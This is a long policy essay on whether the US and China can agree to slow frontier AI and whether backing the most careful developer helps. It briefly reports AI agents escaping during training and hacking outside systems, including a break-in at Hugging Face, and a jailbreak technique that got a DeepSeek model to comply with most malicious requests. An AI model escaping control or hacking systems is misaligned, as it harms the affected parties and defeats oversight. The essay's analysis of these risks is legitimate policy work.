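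Chinese officials speak warmly of AI governance, but they do not accept a slower pace in any of these statements. China and the United States also want different kinds of agreement. Xi has promoted a global framework, especially among developing countries, whereas Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

A public refusal may be a bargaining position. A leader who seems eager for a deal will have to concede more to get it, so even one who wants an agreement has a reason to refuse at first. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with it that abolished a class of missiles. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025 and cut them to 30 per cent in May.

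How far a refusal should change anyone's mind depends on how often each kind of leader would make it. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 per cent chance that a government would accept a verified limit on AI. The percentages in the middle columns are invented, and the last column follows from them:

| What the government does | How likely if it would accept a limit | How likely if it never would | Chance that it would accept, after seeing this |
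|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects limits in public | 60% | 95% | 14% |
| Opens a hotline | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Pays for joint trials of inspection equipment | 40% | 4% | 71% |

Speeches and hotlines are only weak evidence that a government would agree to limits, because a government with no interest in limits would also give speeches and set up hotlines. Joint trials of inspection equipment would be much stronger evidence, since a government with no interest in limits would be unlikely to bother with them. Neither government has announced any such trials.

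Some of Washington's actions are better evidence of its position than Trump's statements. It has pressed other members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. It would have little reason to do this if its refusal were only a tactic against Beijing, so its opposition to a global regulator is probably sincere. But the administration has kept open the possibility of a deal with China alone, and the two countries have already made two small ones.

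Washington's decision to tighten chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit is harder to interpret. It may have wanted to apply pressure before negotiating, or it may prefer staying ahead to negotiating. Bessent's comments suggest the second, since he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The administration is also divided. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, described disagreements over AI policy at the start of September, and Bessent has differed publicly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Officials who disagree about chips may also disagree about what to offer China in return for restraint.

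### What to expect from Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the American preparations make an agreement to slow AI there unlikely. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 September, American officials asked for a hands-off approach and no new rules (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official as saying that Washington would keep up the pressure until the leaders met. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) had reported that the United States was cutting back the summit's agenda.

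A thin G20 agenda would leave the two presidents time for their own business, but trade will probably take up most of that time. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports each way, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says both sides might start with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. On AI, a modest success in Miami would be a written definition of an incident, or a single text of the military understanding, published by both governments.

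### The White House Accord

The American companies have made their own agreement with Trump. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

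1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
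4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord has some value. Meta and xAI, which received a D in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, have now publicly endorsed outside audits, and a journalist or shareholder can ask whether they have hired an auditor. The accord also covers models during training, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. But every report goes to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to stop or wait.

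On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Internal checks are weak because executives can overrule the staff who find a problem. Opponents in Congress also blocked a bill on mandatory review that day, so companies still submit their models to the government only if they choose to.

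The signatories disagree about what the accord will lead to. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The text is consistent with both views, since it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### What became of earlier pledges

Companies have made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined later. These included letting independent experts test models before release, protecting model weights (the parameters a model learns), and labeling AI-generated content.

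*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded the 16 companies that made the commitments, using only what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the low scores show poor disclosure more than poor security. But even if a company keeps its promise, that does little to reassure rivals who can't check.

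The commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below that level. They also agreed to publish their rules before a summit in Paris in February 2025.

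Most of the leading American companies published something in time, though some of them probably would not have done so without the deadline. Zhipu and the French company Mistral missed it. xAI produced a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its word.

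No company has publicly stopped developing a model because the Seoul commitments required it to. Anthropic signed them and, 21 months later, withdrew its own promise to pause.

Companies tend to keep promises to produce documents and run tests, which take little time. They are much less reliable about anything that would delay a product or that outsiders can't see. If the White House Accord follows the same pattern, the signatories will set up committees and hire auditors, but it is much less certain that they would follow an auditor's recommendation to delay a product in the week of a rival's launch.

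### Congress after the midterms

A law would bind even companies that ignore a pledge, but Congress has not passed one that slows frontier AI. In September, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and the new members take their seats in January 2027.

The Democratic majority will choose which bills reach a vote. It can also call executives to testify and demand documents from their companies. It can't easily enact laws Trump opposes, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Its best opportunity may be to attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill.

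Democrats don't necessarily want a slowdown, either. Their leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, also fears falling behind China. But support for some regulation crosses party lines. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI by 99 votes to 1. That protected the states' right to make rules, but many senators who voted that way would oppose a rule that made American companies wait.

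A treaty with China would face a higher barrier, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. In 1999 the treaty banning all nuclear tests won only 48 of the 67 votes it needed. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did. A slowdown that lasted until 2040, as the AI Futures Project recommends, would have to survive three American presidential elections.

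### What companies ask for and what they pay for

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now both say they want common limits, but they disagree on which ones. Even people worried about AI have reacted differently to Amodei's November outline. Häggström, for example, thinks Anthropic would risk too little.

Trump's opposition to strong regulation makes Amodei's and Altman's requests for it harder to interpret. A company that asks for a law the president has ruled out gains a reputation for responsibility and is unlikely to have to obey the law soon. Both men may be sincere, but we can't tell from requests that carry so little risk, and lobbying and political donations are better evidence.

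OpenAI's record is mixed. In 2024 it opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, arguing that such rules should be federal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favour strict state laws on AI. Anthropic supported a weaker law that California passed in 2025. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

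Anthropic has therefore spent money supporting some of what it says it wants, while Brockman has spent money opposing at least some laws that would bind his company. OpenAI could reply that it opposes having fifty different state laws and would welcome a single national one. The best test would be whether both companies' lobbyists supported the same bill in Congress, including the part that makes a company wait. If they did, the companies' calls for pacing would be much more convincing.

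The companies' fundraising plans show how much they would give up by slowing down. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Meanwhile, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and on the day of the accord it launched products designed to make AI more independent. Investors who have paid for fast growth will press a company to oppose limits that apply only to it, and perhaps also limits that apply to every company.

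### What the public wants

Most Americans polled have favoured slower AI for years, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023 YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent were in favour. The research group Rethink Priorities worded the question differently that month and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

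In a Gallup poll in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted to develop it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, so Gallup's result deserves more weight.

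All these polls were taken before the break-in at Hugging Face, and none of the pollsters asked whether the United States should slow down if China does not, which is the choice politicians say they face. People might answer that question very differently from one about both countries slowing down together. Even a majority of 80 per cent puts little pressure on a senator if nearly all of those voters choose a candidate because of other issues, such as prices or immigration.

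The Chinese public would also put less pressure on its government to slow AI than the American public would. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Chinese opinion matters less to an agreement because Xi doesn't have to win elections, but it gives him little reason to slow down.

### Forecasts of an agreement

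Two days before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. The results in September and November fit that judgement well. Garekar thought neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident.

Neither journalist gave a probability or a date, which makes their forecasts hard to score. A forecast of a deal is also ambiguous unless whoever quotes it says what kind of agreement it concerns. The United States and China have arguably already reached an agreement on AI in 2026, because they agreed on a dialogue and a channel. They have not agreed on a limit to training, with inspections, and nothing in the preparations for Miami suggests that they will by the end of the year.

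The break-in at Hugging Face, which did little damage, partly tested Garekar's condition. In the ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the two governments set up their incident channel and the companies signed the accord. The break-in may not have caused either, because Trump and Xi had been discussing guardrails since May. A more damaging accident might produce real limits, but it might also make them less likely if each government blamed the other's models and decided that it needed better ones of its own.

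## Backing the best-placed developer instead

An agreement to slow AI may come too late or not at all. People who expect this argue instead that if someone will win the race regardless, talent, money and political support should go to the most careful developer able to win.

Supporters need only believe that the chosen developer is safer than whoever would win without their help, not that it is safe. A careful developer can also do good without winning. It can publish safety methods for rivals to copy and tell the public what the newest models can do, and its AI may help defend people against systems that others have built carelessly. Amodei claims all three benefits for Anthropic in his November essay.

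The policy also insures against failed diplomacy, because a careful company will still be near the front if talks between Washington and Beijing collapse. This is a better argument than the claim that nobody can stop the race, because it holds even if an agreement has a fair chance of success. But supporters who make this argument must also ask whether their help would lower that chance.

### Companies founded to beat a worse company

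In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI. He thought that in that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December, they and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

OpenAI's 2018 charter was meant to keep this reasoning from ending in a race. The company feared that competitors would have no time for precautions in the last stage before artificial general intelligence, so it promised to stop competing with a careful rival that got close first and to help it instead. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years.

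This clause is the most consistent company version of the argument, since anyone who cares only about having a good winner should be willing to help someone else win. OpenAI has never announced that it was using the clause. The closest it came was in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then, according to press reports, asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days.

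Amodei had left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he explains that he and his co-founders doubted that OpenAI's leaders took the dangers seriously. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that it shows responsible practices are possible and then uses market pressure to spread them. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

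The pressure works mainly through hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

### A country, or one merged project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known case for backing a country. He expected general AI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought an American lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave room to slow down at the most dangerous point. He wanted the companies to tighten security first, because a thief could wipe out the lead in a day.

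Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months, also argues that if Chinese developers were close behind, American companies would feel more pressure to skip safety tests and governments would be more reluctant to regulate. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful, noting that as of last year only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That is a large difference in protection against misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

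Aschenbrenner and Anthropic value a lead in AI partly because it would allow more time for safety work. The Trump administration also wants the lead but has shown little interest in using it that way, and Trump has rejected any slowdown. Someone who backs the United States to gain time for safety is therefore relying on a government that does not share that aim.

Aschenbrenner also expected Washington to gather the leading companies' researchers into a single secure project by 2027 or 2028. He expected allies to join, much as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. A merger would increase the usable lead, because the leading American company is at most a few months ahead of another American company, while a project that included all the leading American companies would be about seven months ahead of the nearest Chinese developer.

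The drawback of a single project is that one theft, one mistake or one bad government could decide the outcome for everyone. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively argued against a single Western project, largely because it would concentrate power. A merger would also end the race to the top, which depends on staff and customers having somewhere else to go. Chinese officials would probably see such a project as a bid for dominance, whatever its founders said.

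### What five points of support are worth

Suppose a careful developer has a 30 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, an 80 per cent chance of a safe outcome. Its rival has a 70 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 60 per cent chance of a safe outcome. The overall chance of safety is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60, or 66 per cent.

Now suppose that support moves 5 points of win probability from the rival to the careful developer. The overall chance becomes 0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 60, or 67 per cent. The gain is one point, which is 5 per cent of the 20-point gap in safety between the two developers.

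The same support may also speed up the race, leaving both developers less time for precautions. If that lowers each one's chance of a safe outcome by a single point, the gain disappears. On the other hand, a race to the top might make the rival more careful. With the same starting odds, the effects combine like this:

| Win probability moved | Safety gap | Safety lost by both to speed | Safety the rival gains by copying | Overall change |
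|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 points | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 points | 20 points | 1 point | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 1 point | 0 | −0.75 |
| 5 points | 20 points | 1 point | 2 points | +1.3 |
| None | 20 points | 1 point | 2 points | +0.4 |

In the last row, the careful developer is no more likely to win, but the support still does some good because the rival, which will probably win, is now safer. If Anthropic does change how its competitors behave, that may matter more than whether it beats them.

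Even a small acceleration could raise the risk by one percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Suppose two more years would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10. That is one point for every 2.4 months, so support that brought superintelligence forward by about ten weeks would cancel the gain from raising the developer's chance of winning by five points.

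None of these inputs is well known. Test scores and release dates give some evidence about who is ahead, and a little about speed. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars or a hundred researchers would change a company's odds.

The safety gap is the hardest to estimate. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade, a C+. But CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, says in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. Both judgements concern today's models. If neither company can align a superintelligence, the gap will be close to zero when one is built, and supporting the better-placed company will only make that happen sooner.

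Supporters also need to ask whose chance of winning would fall if Anthropic's rose. It would probably be mostly OpenAI's or Google's, because American companies are close together and Chinese ones are months behind. Even if the weak safeguards on DeepSeek's models are a reason to back the United States over China, they are hardly a reason to back Anthropic over OpenAI.

### What the careful newcomers did to the race

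DeepMind's founders were worried enough about AI to ask Google for an ethics board when they sold the company. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google, and Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI. In July 2023, four months after signing the letter that called for a pause, Musk announced xAI, and in 2024 OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence. Each founder had reasons to think the existing developers were too careless or were the wrong people. Together they turned one serious contender into several, which makes the race more dangerous in most of the models of it.

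OpenAI is the clearest case of a counterweight that sped up the race. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public, partly for fear of what it might output. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared an emergency, released a chatbot within four months, and then merged the company's two AI laboratories.

Anthropic's early record is better. Amodei said at CFR that his company held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it didn't want to start a race. Anthropic probably gave up a great deal by waiting. OpenAI started the race anyway, which shows how little one careful company can do.

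More recently, Anthropic has been setting the pace. Taken literally, Fable 5.2's brief public lead means Anthropic advanced the frontier by about a week. The true effect could be larger, because OpenAI might have worked more slowly without Anthropic so close. Amodei concedes that although being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The evidence that Anthropic changed other companies' norms is fairly good, though Amodei overstates it. He told CFR that the other companies all followed within a few months of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, but OpenAI took three months, Google DeepMind eight and Meta about seventeen. The British government was also pressing for such policies before its November 2023 summit, as the hosts of the Seoul summit did later. Still, CA23 is critical, which gives more weight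 to its concession that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

Weaker norms can spread the same way. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, and OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. That may be a coincidence, but a company that claims credit for spreading stronger norms has to accept that it could also spread weaker ones.

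### Has any leader spent its lead on safety?

OpenAI had the best opportunity, because for most of the year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival had a clearly comparable model. In July 2023 it announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

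This is only one case, but it is the one that most resembles the plan. OpenAI was founded with safety in mind, had a real lead and made a specific promise. It tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, but it used most of its lead to build products.

Anthropic has made smaller sacrifices more recently, including delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. CA23 infers a larger plan from the company's behaviour, which is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, then finish developing the AI and use it to make the world safe from everyone else's. Anthropic has announced no such plan, and Amodei's definition of the race to the top is hard to reconcile with it. CA23's main objection, which would apply to any version of the plan, is that Anthropic would have less than a month for the pause, judging by its recent performance.

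The national lead of about seven months would be more useful only if the leading American companies slowed down together. If Anthropic alone stopped for seven months, OpenAI would take the lead within weeks, and the United States would be no more careful than before. Washington would have to make every leading American company slow down, or let them agree to do so. Backing America would then become a proposal to slow the race, with the same need for limits, inspectors and penalties.

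### Choosing one's own side

Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early research behind today's AI, observes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that each American company believes it must win the race because only it would deploy the technology morally. He rejects this argument whoever makes it. Five developers might each be 60 per cent sure that they are the most careful, but at most one can be right, so their confidence should average no more than 20 per cent.

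Some developer must still be the most careful, and an outsider with nothing to gain could work out which one, but few of the people making the choice are outsiders. Employees tend to favour their employer, and Americans tend to favour the United States. Supporters of a developer can show good faith by writing down in advance what would make them switch to another. OpenAI's charter came close to doing this, although it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified.

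The leading developer also benefits from the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks every step of Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic and expects the company to revise any step that hinders it. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, pressed this charge in October by listing nine things that he thought a company with Anthropic's stated fears would not do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of the promise to pause, and a comment made after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by citing decisions that had cost his company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons,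 the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but suspects that Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

The most awkward item was a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz writes that the draft would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything the company would ultimately like. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, and his November outline leaves the states free to go further in most areas.

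So public criticism led the company to change its position within about a month. That counts against Karpf's prediction, at least in this case, but supports his advice not to let the leader write the rules. An interested party can be right, but the more it stands to gain, the more carefully people should check its claims.

### Best available, and still not good enough

Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic's approach suits a world in which safety is difficult but achievable with competence and care. If the problem is much harder, a well-run company will fail too. Amodei clearly believes that competence and care can be enough, since he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. But Hubinger, who runs the relevant research for him, says that the company has no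 plan yet for superintelligence.

Responding to the November essay, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a poor bargain if Anthropic's "top" is too low. He also cites a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

That admission matters because if a company in second place had, say, four-fifths of the leader's influence, Anthropic could let a rival release first, give up a fifth of its influence and stop pushing the frontier forward. Amodei answers that being in front gives far more leverage, which he says he has learned repeatedly. He may be right, but his evidence is his own experience, and Anthropic has spent much less time in the lead than behind it.

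### What the winner could do with its victory

The calculation above treats an outcome as safe if people keep control of the AI. But people could still lose their freedom to whoever gives it orders. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He noted that the companies own huge data centres, understand the models best and could influence many millions of users.

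Suppose any winner has a 10 per cent chance of abusing its position. The careful developer's 80 per cent falls to 72 and the rival's 60 falls to 54, so the gap between them shrinks only from 20 points to 18. The risk of abuse is therefore a weak reason to prefer one developer to another, but a better reason to distrust the plan as a whole, because the long lead that supporters want for their developer makes abuse possible.

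Defenders of the country version reply that courts, elections and a free press would restrain an American winner. Those checks are real, and China has nothing like them. But they have never had to restrain anyone with a superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman expect them to fail.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls it childish to imagine good countries in an arms race against the autocrats, and faults Amodei for never mentioning the United Nations in an earlier essay. The UN is a doubtful alternative while its strongest members refuse to be bound. But the objection identifies a risk that the calculation leaves out. Backing one country gives the other a reason to race harder, and perhaps to attack.

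### Leave, stay or change employer

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage that contributes most directly to a model's raw capability. *They're 'playing with our lives'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that he had moved from OpenAI in search of a more cautious company. He had therefore followed the advice to back the most careful developer, and concluded that the advice was wrong.

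Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that trying to solve alignment in a hurry required "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thought coordination was a better one, since the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement among American companies more realistic. Preventing a global race, he thought, might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

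Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct about the danger, but that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. He stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees the exchange as evidence of a trap in which everyone involved believes in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone. Hubinger and Coxon largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether someone inside a leading company does more good than harm, and whether any alternative exists.

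Joe Benton worked under Hubinger on Anthropic's safety team. He left two weeks before he published his reasons on 11 September, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He describes colleagues who feel caught between continuing, which risks taking part in enormous harm, and stopping, which lets less conscientious people take their places. He chose to join METR, the sort of independent evaluator that Amodei wants inside every frontier company. He thinks governments will not restrain AI while the public can't see what the companies are doing.

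A month later, Bengio asked employees of frontier companies to leave if they truly put safety first. He acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model.

The value of this advice depends on the job. If a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses some speed until it finds a replacement, and the world loses little safety work. If a safety researcher leaves, the replacement may care less or know less, and if every worried person leaves, nobody will remain to raise an alarm. Whistleblowing and evaluation both depend on conscientious insiders. A resignation also draws attention. Coxon's did, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown within a week of it, though he may have nearly finished the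 essay already. Resignations would attract less notice as they became common.

Bengio wants some of those who leave to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. So he is also backing a developer, but LawZero doesn't compete at the frontier and has no shareholders to satisfy, so supporting it should speed up the race much less than supporting a frontier developer would. But $200 million is less than a thousandth of what investors put into American AI in 2025, and OpenAI also began as a nonprofit that promised to put humanity before profit. Within four years it needed so much computing power that it created a company that people could invest in.

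In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". By this standard, a company that defends its racing as a necessity should campaign harder than anyone to end the race.

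### Backing a leader while seeking an agreement

Amodei wants to do both. He promises that the coordinated pacing in his September plan would not sacrifice the American lead. In his November essay, he describes the same plan as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that the two parts help each other, because talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

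History gives this little support. In 1946 the United States had the largest lead possible because it was the only country with an atomic bomb. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, offered the United Nations a plan for international control, under which America would give up its bombs once inspectors and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, refused to accept inspections before American disarmament. The superpowers limited their long-range missiles only in 1972, when they were roughly equal. Japan did accept a smaller fleet than America's in 1922, but it got security in its own region in return. A country that is behind seems to need either near equality or a valuable concession before it will accept limits.

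So a lead may help persuade China to negotiate, but only if Washington is willing to give up part of it in return. Treating export controls as permanent therefore conflicts with seeking an agreement, because Washington would probably have to give them up to get one.

They conflict less if supporters choose carefully what kind of help to give:

- More chips and capability researchers improve a developer's odds, but they also speed up the race.
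- Better protection against theft and distillation lengthens the lead without making the leader any faster.
- Export controls slow the follower, at the cost of greater hostility, and can serve as a bargaining chip if Washington is prepared to lift them.
- Safety research that the developer publishes, and evaluators whose methods any company can use, make every possible winner safer.

In the calculation, protection against theft raises the best-placed developer's chance of winning while barely affecting the pace of development, and published research improves safety no matter who wins. Both would still be useful if governments reached an agreement. Money for a larger training run is the most doubtful kind of support, though it is the kind investors mostly give.

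Supporters can also attach conditions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. An employee, investor or government customer could ask the company to name that evidence now, and to repeat its June offer to slow down if other leading developers verifiably do the same. That offer would be a much larger concession from a company six months ahead than it was from Anthropic when its rivals were level with it, because the company in the lead would be giving up a victory.
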